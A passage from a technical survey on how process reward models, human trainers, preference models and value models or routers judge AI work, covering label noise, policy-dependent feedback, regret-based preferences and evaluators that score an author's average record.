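Gadetsky and colleagues draw a different conclusion from similar results, arguing that a PRM can be useful without locating errors perfectly. In their best-of-8 test, ten PRMs with very different training all scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. Their argument is reasonable for someone who only needs the right answer, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know whether a proof or calculation is correct, and best-of-8 can't measure how well a PRM checks that.

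#### Scores on the last step, and how to combine scores

Zhang and colleagues found another sign that PRMs were forecasting outcomes. They checked which step got the lowest score in each of the eight answers. In four public PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's, the final step scored lowest more than 40% of the time, compared with the 17% expected by chance for a six-step solution. First mistakes usually come early, but a forecast can drop furthest at the end, when the final answer determines whether the solution counts as correct.

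The difference also affects how to combine step scores into one score for a solution. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, given that the earlier ones are, then multiplying them gives the probability that the whole solution is correct. But a success probability already accounts for all later steps, so multiplying counts the same risks repeatedly. Suppose one solution has four steps with success probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and another has two steps that both score 0.5. The products are 0.24 and 0.25, so multiplying ranks the second solution higher, even though the first has certainly reached the right answer, while using only the last score ranks the first higher.

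Zhang and colleagues found that scoring a solution by its last step's score generally worked better for PRMs trained on rollouts, while multiplying the step scores or taking their minimum worked better for those trained on human or judge labels. But Math-Shepherd's public PRM, which was trained on rollouts, did about equally well with the last score (64.1%) and the product (64.2%). Gadetsky and colleagues also found the last score slightly better for a PRM meant to estimate step correctness. So you can't reliably tell what a PRM has learned from which rule works best for it.

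#### Cutoffs and consensus filtering

The hard rule lets many repaired mistakes through. Zhang and colleagues tried requiring more of the eight completions to succeed, but results got worse on both tests as the requirement rose. A stricter rule catches more invalid steps but also rejects more valid ones. If the completer succeeds from a valid step 20% of the time, the hard rule marks that step wrong 17% of the time, and a rule requiring two successes marks it wrong 50% of the time. If it repairs an invalid step 30% of the time, requiring two successes raises the chance of catching that step from 6% to 26%. Whether the stricter rule is worthwhile depends on how common each case is, and in Qwen's data it apparently wasn't.

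Consensus filtering did work. The team kept a solution only if the LLM judge and the rollouts agreed on where the first mistake was. They agreed on only about 40% of the 860,000 solutions, but a PRM trained on those did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. Soft and hard labels had performed about equally on the unfiltered data, but hard labels were clearly better after filtering.

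The team then applied the filter to 3 million solutions, kept 1.5 million and trained two PRMs for release. The 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% on best-of-8, and the 72-billion one scored 78.3 and 69.3%. Both beat the majority vote. When a solution reached the right answer through a wrong step, the smaller PRM found that step 53.9% of the time and the larger one 58.1%. Both PRMs also outscored the judge used for filtering, which scores only 61.2 on ProcessBench when prompted directly, even though it was one of the two sources of their labels. But filtering can't remove an error that both sources make, and the judge and the completers were all Qwen models, which may make some of the same errors.

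### The best scores now

*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) compares models on ProcessBench. Its 14-billion-parameter PRM averages 75.8, below the 78.3 of Qwen's much larger PRM from 2025. The highest score in the table is 87.9, from o1-mini, a 2024 OpenAI reasoning model that had no special training for this task and was only prompted to find the first error.

*GPRM* also slightly changes what the evaluator judges. Its PRM reads the rest of the solution before judging a step, and its developers want it to accept a detour that looks mistaken if later reasoning makes good use of it. This reduced the share of cases in which the PRM mislocated the first error from 37.6% to 15.7%. It also lets later steps affect the verdict on an earlier one, although the PRM sees only the steps the actor wrote, not a completer's continuations.

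ProcessBench is now too easy for strong LLM judges in at least one respect. *OPV* (2025) found that most long-reasoning models score above 90% when they only have to say whether a solution contains an error, without locating it. The paper suggests that the models that wrote the solutions, which didn't reason at length before answering, made fairly elementary mistakes. The benchmark is still hard for PRMs trained without good step labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a very low score for a PRM trained on pseudo-labels, and concludes that step annotations remain particularly important.

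*Hard2Verify* (2025) is a more demanding test that requires a verdict on every step of solutions to very hard, open-ended mathematics problems. Like the Qwen team, it criticizes PRMs for measuring whether a step could lead to a correct answer, "not whether the step is correct in any absolute sense".

### Cleaning up rollout labels

Consensus filtering relies on a large judge. Ding and colleagues tried to repair the labels using only information from the completer. They call the completer's success rate on the whole problem its self-confidence, and divide the soft label by it:

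$$\hat{y} = \min\!\left(\frac{y^{\text{soft}}}{\text{self-confidence}},\ 1\right)$$

If a completer solves a problem only 30% of the time, a step from which it also succeeds 30% of the time gets the full label of 1. This is meant to make strong and weak completers give the same step similar labels. Ding and colleagues use this soft label only for the two steps before the point where every completion fails, because a late label is most likely to have hidden the real mistake there, and they use hard labels for the other steps. They also skip problems that the completer seldom solves. For the remaining problems, they assume that a solution with the right answer has no errors and don't check its steps.

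The division corrects for the general difficulty of a problem, but not for a completer's particular strengths and weaknesses. In the sum-of-squares example, the weak actor's self-confidence is 0.24 and the strong actor's is 0.883. Dividing by these raises the weak actor's label for step A, a valid step, from 0.10 to 0.42, but it also raises the strong actor's label for step C, an invalid one, from 0.80 to 0.91.

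The method worked well even with a small completer. A PRM trained on 101,000 solutions, with labels from a completer of 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 56.8 on ProcessBench, about the same as the 56.5 of a PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K. Adding labels from two larger completers raised the average to 59.1. On OlympiadBench, this improved PRM found more of the errors than the one trained on human labels, but it passed only 48% of the correct solutions, compared with 87%, so it raised false alarms about four times as often.

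The noise-aware study deals with the two kinds of wrong label separately. For repaired mistakes, an LLM judge reads each successful rollout and checks whether a later step explicitly corrects the one in question. If so, the rollout counts as a failure. With one 7-billion-parameter completer, this raised label accuracy from 61% to as much as 71%, and the resulting PRM's ProcessBench score from 30.4 to 44.3. Noticing a correction is easier than finding a mistake, which is the judge's task in consensus filtering. But a completer may write the right number in its next line without mentioning the error, which leaves no explicit correction for the judge to detect.

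Failed rollouts are harder to deal with because a later failure isn't evidence about the earlier step, so the method uses the PRM itself to handle them. After a first round of training, the PRM scores its own training data, and its score replaces any label that differs from it by more than a set amount. Three rounds of this brought the average to 57.4.

In one of the study's examples, a solution treats 481 as prime, though it is 13 × 37. The PRM trained on ordinary rollout labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100, and the final version gave it 35.8. In another, a solution correctly converts 212 in base 3 to 23 in base 10. The first PRM gave this step 40.3, and the final version gave it 89.1. Replacing labels this way assumes that the PRM is usually right when it strongly disagrees with them. If the completer fails nearly every time after a certain kind of valid step, the PRM will learn to reject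 that kind of step too, so it will agree with the wrong labels and they won't be replaced.

### Labels that need no completer

An LLM judge can label a step without anyone finishing the solution. A developer asks it whether the step is correct, so in principle it evaluates validity, but its labels can only be as good as its mathematics. When Zheng and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5 models to find the first error, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 32.6 on ProcessBench and the 72-billion-parameter model scored 61.2.

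Current models are much better but still struggle with advanced proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) asked models in July 2026 to judge proofs written by other models, and gave credit for a correct verdict only if the reasons and the location of any error also matched the experts' notes. The best model overall, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, got credit on 78% of the valid proofs but only 56% of the invalid ones. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b got credit on 95% and 32%. A judge like that would label many wrong steps in the training data as correct. Models that were good at writing proofs were generally also good at checking them, so a judge's labels also depend on competence, though the judge's rather than the actor's.

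The labelling question also has to be clear. *PRO-Step* (2026) used the reasoning model QwQ-32B to label the steps of systems that search for documents before answering. People agreed with 84% of its labels in a sample of 50 runs. In a separate check, agreement with a frontier model was strong on answers (a kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), moderate on searches (0.52) and close to chance on reasoning steps (0.12). The instructions were to judge whether a reasoning step provided "new useful information", which is a test of progress rather than validity, and *PRO-Step* attributes the disagreement to the subjectivity of that judgement. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the check.

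Gadetsky and colleagues get labels from a language model without asking it to judge the steps. They assume a position for the first mistake, insert a plus sign after each step before it and a minus sign after the mistake, and measure the probability the model assigns to those signs. They score several solutions together, so that earlier ones serve as examples for later ones, and train a PRM to choose the most probable positions for the mistakes. The PRM averaged 48 on ProcessBench, against 37 for the same model judging one solution at a time.

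The model that supplies the probabilities must already be able to recognise mistakes. The method can also reward consistency alone. When every solution in the group had its mistake at the same position, the probabilities sometimes became misleadingly high, and the researchers had to add a correction.

*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) labels steps without rollouts by measuring how far each step moves a language model's probabilities toward the known answer. PRMs trained on these labels beat PRMs trained on rollout labels on all four parts of ProcessBench. The labels still depend on which model supplies the probabilities, because a valid step that the model can't use may not raise its probability of the answer.

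A formal proof checker comes closest to labelling whether a step is valid, because its result doesn't depend on any model's ability to finish the solution. For logic puzzles, *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) turns each step into a separate inference and checks it with Z3, a program that tests whether logical formulas can all be true together. For grade-school word problems, it uses the proof assistant Isabelle, after a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model translates the problem into Isabelle's language.

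The checker can't detect whether that translation is faithful. If the translation of the flamingo problem left out that the neighbours bring the six repainted birds back, the lawn would have 30 pink flamingos and no white ones. Isabelle would then correctly verify a difference of 30, although the answer to the original problem is 24.

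## Human trainers who grade relative to the learner

The people who labelled PRM800K and ProcessBench had instructions to judge individual steps. Someone who trains a learner in real time rewards or punishes each action, but can also see whether the learner is improving. These trainers rate the same action differently depending on how the learner behaved before.

### The virtual dog

For *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. After every move, the trainer set a slider between −50 and 50. Negative settings meant scolding or a mild electric shock, positive ones meant praise and treats, and 0 meant doing nothing.

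The researchers told each trainer that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest safe path. In the first two runs, the dog behaved as described. In the third, every dog took the detour, so all the trainers rated the same first move after the same amount of training, and only the dog's record differed.

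| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating of the same move | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Ratings for the bad dog differed significantly from those for each of the other two dogs, which didn't differ significantly from each other. Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, but those trainers might have been getting tired. Tiredness can't explain the difference here, because every group had watched two runs. The trainers saw the behaviour and also got the description, so the design doesn't show which one they were responding to.

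### From praise to silence

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that the advantage function, which compares an action with what the learner would typically do, is a good model of this feedback. An invented version of the dog's task shows why. The dog chooses one route per run and earns 0 points for going through the green, 6 for taking the detour and 10 for taking the shortest safe path.

| Learner | Chance of green / detour / shortest | Average value | Advantage of detour | Advantage of shortest |
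|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 90% / 5% / 5% | 0.8 | +5.2 | +9.2 |
| Improving | 10% / 80% / 10% | 5.8 | +0.2 | +4.2 |
| Nearly trained | 0% / 5% / 95% | 9.8 | −3.8 | +0.2 |
| Trained | 0% / 0% / 100% | 10 | −4.0 | 0 |

A trainer whose feedback equals the advantage would praise the shortest path a lot at first, then less, and finally not at all, even though the path is always worth 10 points. MacGlashan and colleagues call this pattern diminishing returns. It saves the trainer effort, and nobody has to decide when training is over. In the second pattern, policy shaping, the trainer praises a beginner for taking the detour but punishes the learner for it after it has improved. This gives the learner a direction to move in even when it is far from the target. In the third, differential feedback, bigger improvements earn bigger rewards. A beginner, for example, gets 9.2 for the shortest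 path and 5.2 for the detour.

The experiment only partly fits this account. The alright dog always takes the detour, so the detour's advantage is zero, yet trainers gave this dog the lowest mean rating of the three. That looks more like grading against the best route. Trainers may have used both standards, giving credit when a dog improved and otherwise marking it down for not taking the best route.

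### How a learner can unlearn good behaviour

TAMER, an older algorithm, learns to predict the trainer's feedback for each action in each situation, then takes the action with the highest prediction. This works if the feedback for an action stays the same as the learner improves. Suppose TAMER has learned from feedback given to a beginner and predicts 9.2 for the shortest path and 5.2 for the detour. It now takes the shortest path nearly every time, so the trainer's praise for it shrinks to 0.2, and the prediction falls too. The prediction for the detour stays at 5.2 because the learner no longer takes it and gets no new feedback on it. Once the prediction for the shortest path drops below 5.2, the learner goes back to the detour. TAMER skips moments without feedback, so the prediction would not fall if the trainer gave no feedback instead of faint praise.

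MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. Using TAMER, they first taught it to stay still when it saw a pink ball, giving many quick rewards that added up to a large one. They then taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both objects in view, it correctly stayed still, but when they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier total, so it lowered the feedback TAMER predicted for staying still below the feedback it predicted for driving forward.

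### COACH and its successors

Their own algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses feedback to change the policy directly. If the learner takes action *a* in state *s* and the trainer gives feedback *f*, the policy's parameters θ change by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where α sets the size of the change. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, however faint the praise, and zero feedback changes nothing, so a learner that has earned its trainer's silence keeps its behaviour. Policy-gradient methods, a standard family in reinforcement learning, use the same formula with $Q^\pi$ or $A^\pi$ in place of *f*. COACH in effect makes the trainer the critic. If the feedback equals the advantage, COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. A trainer can't see the policy, though, and has to estimate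 it by watching.

The TurtleBot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, but only the three simplest with TAMER. The trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used diminishing returns and differential feedback, which COACH was designed for, so the comparison favoured COACH.

Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, extended the method to neural networks. Their Deep COACH agent learned tasks in the video game Minecraft from raw pixels, with 10 to 15 minutes of human feedback. Deep COACH stores feedback and reuses it after the policy has changed, so it multiplies each stored action's contribution by

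$$\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{then}}(a \mid s)}$$

This corrects for how often the policy takes the action, but it doesn't change the feedback itself. In the table above, the beginner and the nearly trained learner both take the detour 5% of the time. The ratio is 1, so old praise for the detour would count in full, even though the detour's advantage has fallen from +5.2 to −3.8.

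The convergence argument for COACH also depends on what kind of feedback the trainer gives. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, considered three kinds:

- Reward feedback is the immediate reward for the action.
- Policy feedback is 1 if the action is the one the trainer would have chosen and 0 otherwise.
- Advantage feedback compares the action with the learner's current policy.

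They found that the original COACH can settle on a poor policy under the first two, because it ignores the discount factor γ. In their example, going right earns 10 points immediately, while going left earns 4 points and then 10 more a step later. Left is better only if γ is above 0.6 (4 + 10γ > 10), but COACH behaves as if γ were 1 and always chooses left.

Their variant, E-COACH, keeps a running total *e* of the gradients for all the actions so far in the episode, and weights feedback at step *t* by $\gamma^t$:

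$$e \leftarrow e + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \qquad\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\gamma^t f_t\, e$$

Each action thus gets credit for all the feedback that follows it. With reward feedback, that credit averages out to $Q^\pi$. With advantage feedback, only the action's own advantage remains, because later advantages under the learner's own policy average to zero. With policy feedback, the learner collects the most points by always matching the trainer's choice. Shah and colleagues proved convergence in all three cases, though with reward and advantage feedback the learner may converge to a local optimum or a saddle point, where the gradient is also zero. All three proofs assume a consistent trainer, and the one for policy feedback also assumes that E-COACH gets close to the best policy for the points it receives.

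Policy feedback doesn't depend on the learner and advantage feedback does, but E-COACH can learn from either without identifying which kind it receives. That is enough for training a policy. Anyone who wants to reuse the ratings as a record of which actions were right still needs to know which kind of feedback the trainers gave.

### Choosing between two pieces of behaviour

Developers often ask people to compare two pieces of behaviour instead of rating one. To learn from the answers, an algorithm needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is that they tend to pick the segment with the higher partial return, the sum of the rewards within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead pick the segment with less regret, which measures how far its decisions fall short of the best ones:

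$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right] = -\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t)$$

Here σ is the segment, and the star marks the values of an optimal policy. Under either model, the chance of choosing segment 1 over segment 2 is a logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, where *x* is how much higher segment 1's partial return is (in the usual model) or how much lower its regret is (in the regret model). Suppose each step has a reward of −1, and segment 1 takes two steps towards the goal while segment 2 takes two steps away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. Their regrets are 0 and 4, so the regret model predicts that 98% of people will choose segment 1.

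Knox and colleagues tested this with 1,812 choices by 50 people, who had first learned to drive a delivery van around a grid. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing, which means that people's actual choices were typically given probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50%. Regret predicted the choices better than partial return, but neither predicted individual choices well.

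Regret resembles the advantage in COACH, but it compares a decision with optimal behavior rather than the learner's usual behavior. The detour has an optimal advantage of −4 whichever dog takes it, so a preference that follows regret isn't policy-relative.

#### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when people choose by regret but the algorithm assumes they choose by partial return. The function the algorithm learns as a "reward" is then an estimate of the optimal advantage. Using the exact optimal advantage as the reward would do no harm, since the same policies would remain optimal. But a learned estimate can be too high or too low by a constant, because adding the same amount to every step doesn't change any comparison between segments of equal length.

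That constant affects whether the learner tries to finish. If the best action in each state should score 0 but scores +0.1, a dog that walks in a circle of four squares gains 0.4 points per lap and never needs to reach the goal. If every action scores below zero, the dog will try to end the run as soon as possible, even in a task where it should keep going. Knox and colleagues checked this in 1,080 training runs on small grids, with computer-generated preferences. In 75 runs, using the advantage as a reward gave a different result from taking the highest-scoring action. In 73 of those, the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which method did better. Adding examples in which the task has ended and nothing more happens moved the best scores closer to zero but didn't hold them at zero.

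### Labelling preferences with the policy

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) avoids the problem by learning a policy directly from regret-based preferences, without first learning a reward function. It still evaluates every action as if an optimal policy would take over afterwards. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, object that real datasets mix behaviour from good and bad policies. They label each segment with the policy π that produced it, and replace $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$ with $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^*(s)$.

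In the sum-of-squares problem, the strong actor does better from step A and the weak one from step B, so someone who compares their results will sometimes favour A and sometimes B. An algorithm can attribute this contradiction to the difference between the actors if labels identify them, but otherwise has to attribute it to chance.

Cho and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robot-arm tasks. When the data came from a mixture of policies, it beat *Contrastive Preference Learning* on all six. For example, it won by 83.8% to 18.0% at picking an object from a bin when each segment appeared in only one comparison. With the same data, P-IQL, an older method that learns a reward and uses no policy labels, was ahead on three of the six tasks. A test that kept the algorithm but replaced the true policy with a guess gives better evidence for the labels. Performance dropped substantially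 when the data was mixed, but only slightly when it was more uniform. A trained model supplied all the preferences, so the experiment doesn't show whether people's choices depend on the policy in this way.

### From small tasks to language models

Much of this doesn't carry over to the simplest way of rating language models, in which a person compares two answers to the same question. The learner's average cancels out of such a comparison:

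$$A^\pi(s,a_1) - A^\pi(s,a_2) = Q^\pi(s,a_1) - Q^\pi(s,a_2)$$

A trainer who had become harder to please would mark both answers down equally and still choose the same one. If the conversation ends with the answer, the policy has no later actions to take, so Q doesn't depend on the policy either. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, likewise note that training on single-step decisions largely removes the differences between preference models.

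The differences return when a model works over many turns, because a reply's value then depends on what follows. Knox and colleagues (2023) point out that developers trained chat models such as ChatGPT to maximise the score of each reply separately. One can read that score as an immediate reward, which leaves out the rest of the conversation, or as an optimal advantage, which already accounts for it. The code is the same either way, but anyone adding up the scores over a whole conversation would need to know which reading was right.

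Instructions can change what people's choices measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to compare van routes by either partial return or regret. Their choices moved strongly towards the measure they had learned. Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved choices significantly towards partial return, but asking which reflected "better decision-making" did not significantly move them towards regret in the same task. These groups had only nine or ten people each. When people trained in regret moved to an unfamiliar task, the training no longer affected their choices, perhaps because the calculation was tiring.

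The dog experiment is most relevant when raters score one answer at a time, because comparing two answers cancels out the learner's average. A rater who knows that last month's model failed at a task may be generous to a mediocre attempt by its successor. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which annotators who believed they were training a system changed their answers, sometimes against their own judgement, to teach it the norms they wanted. People plausibly also teach when they rate language models, but the size of the effect may be very different than in a game with a cartoon dog.

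## Evaluators that score the author's average record

Some evaluators take the actor shortcut, judging work mostly by its author (the actor that produced it). They learn how often each author tends to be right and give all of that author's work about the same score, whatever the question or step.

Scoring the author's average record is a different fault from scoring success probability. In the sum-of-squares example, the weak actor's success probability was 0.60 after step B and 0.02 after step C, so it depended on the step as well as the actor. An evaluator that takes the actor shortcut would score both steps 0.24, the weak actor's average. It can do this without the author's name, because length, layout and phrasing often reveal the author.

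### Two authors and one evaluator

Suppose two authors each write half of a set of answers. The first is right 90% of the time and the second 30%, so 60% of all the answers are right. An evaluator that can recognise only the author marks everything by the first author right and everything by the second wrong. It is accurate on 90% of the first author's answers and 70% of the second's, or 80% overall. Marking every answer right would be 60% accurate.

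For evaluators that give scores instead of verdicts, a common measure is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

The first author wrote 75% of the right answers and 12.5% of the wrong ones. If we pair a random right answer with a random wrong one, there is a 0.75 × 0.875 = 65.6% chance that the first author wrote the right answer and the second wrote the wrong one, and the evaluator orders these pairs correctly. In 31.3% of pairs, both answers have the same author, so the evaluator scores them equally. In the other 3.1%, it orders them backwards. The AUC is therefore 0.656 + 0.313/2 = 0.81, which would look like a respectable result.

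The evaluator gives every answer by the same author the same score, so its AUC within either author's work is 0.50. A developer who used it to choose among eight answers by the second author would be picking at random and would be right 30% of the time, the same as with no evaluator.

### V0, a value model that reads a policy's record

*V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) analyses this shortcut in a model that forecasts, before a language model starts writing, whether its answer to a prompt will be correct. An ordinary critic has to keep training as its policy changes, whereas V0 needs only a newer record of the policy's results on 256 prompts, each marked as a success or a failure. An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, and a trained adapter condenses them. TabPFN, a model pretrained to make predictions from small tables, then uses the record to forecast success on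 the new prompt.

V0's forecasts are supposed to depend on the policy. In one of the paper's examples, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 4 billion start a problem about complex numbers in nearly the same way, but only the larger one solves it. V0's forecasts would be faulty if they ignored the prompt.

#### Why training rewards the shortcut

Let *Y* be success or failure, *X* the prompt and *C* the policy's record. The mutual information $I(Y;X,C)$ is the amount by which knowing the prompt and the record reduces uncertainty about the outcome. It splits into two parts:

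$$I(Y;X,C) = I(Y;C) + I(Y;X \mid C)$$

The first part is what you can learn from the record alone, mainly how strong the policy is. The second is what the prompt adds once you know the record. An evaluator that takes the actor shortcut captures only the first part.

V0 trains partly on cross-entropy, a standard loss that is lower when the model gives a higher probability to what happened. Zhang and colleagues prove that if average success rates differ at all between policies, a predictor can lower this loss by learning those averages and ignoring the prompt. This works because uncertainty is a concave function of the success rate, so the average uncertainty about the separate policies is less than the uncertainty about their mixture.

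With the two authors above, always predicting a 60% chance of success gives an average log loss of 0.97 bits per answer. Predicting 90% for the first author and 30% for the second gives 0.68 bits. The reduction of about 0.30 bits is $I(Y;C)$, and the evaluator achieves it without reading any answers. Balancing successes and failures in the training data doesn't prevent this. If the authors were right 80% and 20% of the time, the data would be balanced overall, but the author's identity would still predict 80% of the outcomes.

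The theorem shows that the shortcut lowers cross-entropy, but not that training converges to it. A predictor that used both the record and the prompt would have a lower loss still. Zhang and colleagues argue that training favours the averages because they are much easier to learn. That's plausible, but it needs testing.

#### Comparing prompts within one policy

Their remedy is to add a loss that compares two prompts for the same policy. Let $s(x,C)$ be V0's score before it is converted to a probability. If the policy succeeded on prompt $x_i$ and failed on $x_j$, the loss is

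$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(x_i,C) - s(x_j,C)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function. Suppose the two scores are 1.2 and 0.4. The difference is 0.8 and the loss is 0.37. If V0 decides that this policy is very strong and adds 2 to all its scores, they become 3.2 and 2.4, and the difference and the loss stay the same. Any amount that depends only on the policy cancels in this way, just as a learner's average cancels when a person compares two of its answers.

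An evaluator that ignored the prompt would always have a difference of zero and a ranking loss of 0.69, the same as guessing. But the ranking loss doesn't penalise adding the same offset to all of a policy's scores, and V0 needs the right offset to forecast probabilities. Zhang and colleagues therefore train it on a mixture of ranking loss, weighted 0.25, and cross-entropy, weighted 0.75.

#### How well V0 works

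The tests of V0 used three models as GRPO trained them on mathematics problems. They treated each of the roughly 247 checkpoints saved per model as a separate policy and estimated its success rate on each prompt from ten attempts.

The evaluation used three measures. Within-policy AUC measures how well V0 separates the prompts a checkpoint will solve from those it won't, and a pure actor shortcut scores 0.5 on it. Pairwise accuracy measures how often V0 correctly predicts which of two checkpoints does better on the same prompt, and the shortcut can do well on it simply by picking the stronger checkpoint. Calibration error is the mean squared difference between forecast and true success rates. Each cell below lists the results for DeepSeek 1.5B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen2.5 7B, in that order.

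| Method | Within-policy AUC, first pass through the data | Within-policy AUC, all passes | Pairwise accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate on the previous pass | – | 0.84 / 0.86 / 0.73 | 0.42 / 0.43 / 0.37 | 0.45 / 0.33 / 0.78 |
| Reward model that sees only the prompt | 0.54 / 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.54 / 0.63 / 0.69 | – | 0.62 / 0.59 / 0.61 |
| Average over similar past prompts | 0.69 / 0.65 / 0.68 | 0.82 / 0.86 / 0.75 | 0.60 / 0.50 / 0.42 | 0.40 / 0.30 / 0.64 |
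| Ordinary critic, updated at every step | 0.71 / 0.73 / 0.64 | 0.84 / 0.90 / 0.83 | 0.68 / 0.60 / 0.55 | 0.11 / 0.10 / 0.14 |
| Value model retrained from scratch at every step | 0.77 / 0.70 / 0.69 | 0.76 / 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.88 / 0.79 / 0.85 | 0.19 / 0.21 / 0.14 |
| V0 | 0.89 / 0.89 / 0.88 | 0.91 / 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.94 / 0.88 / 0.96 | 0.07 / 0.10 / 0.10 |

V0 did best or tied for best nearly everywhere, but it may have trained on the same prompts with earlier checkpoints. On prompts it had never seen, V0 was still good at identifying the stronger checkpoint, and its pairwise accuracy stayed between 0.80 and 0.90. It was only fair at identifying which prompts were hard for a given checkpoint, as its within-policy AUC fell to between 0.69 and 0.71. The ordinary critic's AUC fell almost to chance, at 0.51 to 0.56.

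Record length made a large difference. With 32 past results instead of 256, V0 had a within-policy AUC of 0.54 and a pairwise accuracy of 0.77, which is close to a pure actor shortcut. A short record shows a policy's overall strength but not which things it does well.

The ranking loss mattered less than the theory might suggest. Training with cross-entropy alone gave a within-policy AUC of 0.686, so the evaluator did not rely solely on the shortcut. Adding the ranking loss raised the AUC to 0.705. The ranking loss alone gave only 0.578, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to overfitting.

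One of V0's main purposes is to decide how many rollouts GRPO should generate for each prompt, and an evaluator that ignored the prompt would be useless for this. If a prompt's rollouts all succeed or all fail, every reward equals the baseline and the policy learns nothing, so it helps to generate more rollouts for prompts that the policy solves only some of the time. When V0's forecasts guided the allocation, the Qwen3 model reached 50.2% on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, compared with 41.0% under ordinary GRPO and 44.6% when success rates from the previous pass guided it. On MATH 500, an easier test, using the previous pass's rates worked slightly better than using V0. A follow-up, *V0.5* (2026), combines V0's forecast with the results of a few rollouts to get a steadier baseline.

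#### Residual orthogonality

The appendix to *V0* proposes a way to check whether a value model has relied on a shortcut. The check uses two rank correlations, one between the forecast errors (predicted value minus true value) and each policy's average success rate, and one between the same errors and each prompt's average success rate across policies. If both are near zero, the errors aren't related to how strong the policy is or how hard the prompt is. Both correlations moved towards zero as V0 trained. Zhang and colleagues found that they didn't when the TabPFN part was also trained, and took this as a sign of overfitting.

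The first correlation detects the actor shortcut poorly. An evaluator that gives the first author 0.9 and the second 0.3 has an average error of zero for both, so an ordinary correlation between its errors and the authors' success rates would be zero. The rank correlation is −0.24 because it disregards the size of the errors, so a nonzero value isn't conclusive either. The second correlation is more useful because the evaluator's errors vary with the difficulty of the questions, which its scores don't account for. If it gives the first author 0.9 on every question, its score is 0.4 too high on a question that the author gets right half the time and 0.1 too low on one that the author always gets right.

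### Routers that keep choosing the strongest model

A router sends each question to one of several language models, so it too must predict which will succeed. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The best performed almost equally well, and all were 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points below an oracle that always picks a model with a right answer if there is one.

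The routers mostly seemed to have learned which models were strong on average. On hard questions, which few models could answer, they chose the strongest overall model about as often as on other questions, even though correct answers were spread much more evenly across the models. These questions made up between 9% and 43% of each benchmark but accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap between the routers and the oracle.

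Some of that gap might have been luck, because an oracle also benefits when a weak model guesses correctly. Lu and colleagues checked this on one benchmark by sampling ten answers and taking the majority result, and about 93% of the gap remained. Training eight of the routers on 13 times as much data, with a larger text encoder and full fine-tuning, raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average. Lu and colleagues suggest giving the router the start of each model's attempt, since the question alone may not be enough to predict which model will do poorly.

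*LLMRank* (2025) also found that many routing methods learn to send most questions to the single best model at a given cost. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), one model was the correct choice for 79.3% of questions, and a router trained with cross-entropy learned to choose it every time. Replacing the questions' features with random numbers, or shuffling the labels, gave the same result. When training weighted every class equally, the router chose other models too, but its overall accuracy dropped to 41.6%.

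Routers may also choose the strongest model too often for another reason. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes work by Lai and Ye, who found that routers overuse the most expensive model as the budget grows. They attribute this to near-ties between the predicted scores of several models, where a small error is enough to change the choice even if the router has read the question.

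### Reward models that recognise the generator

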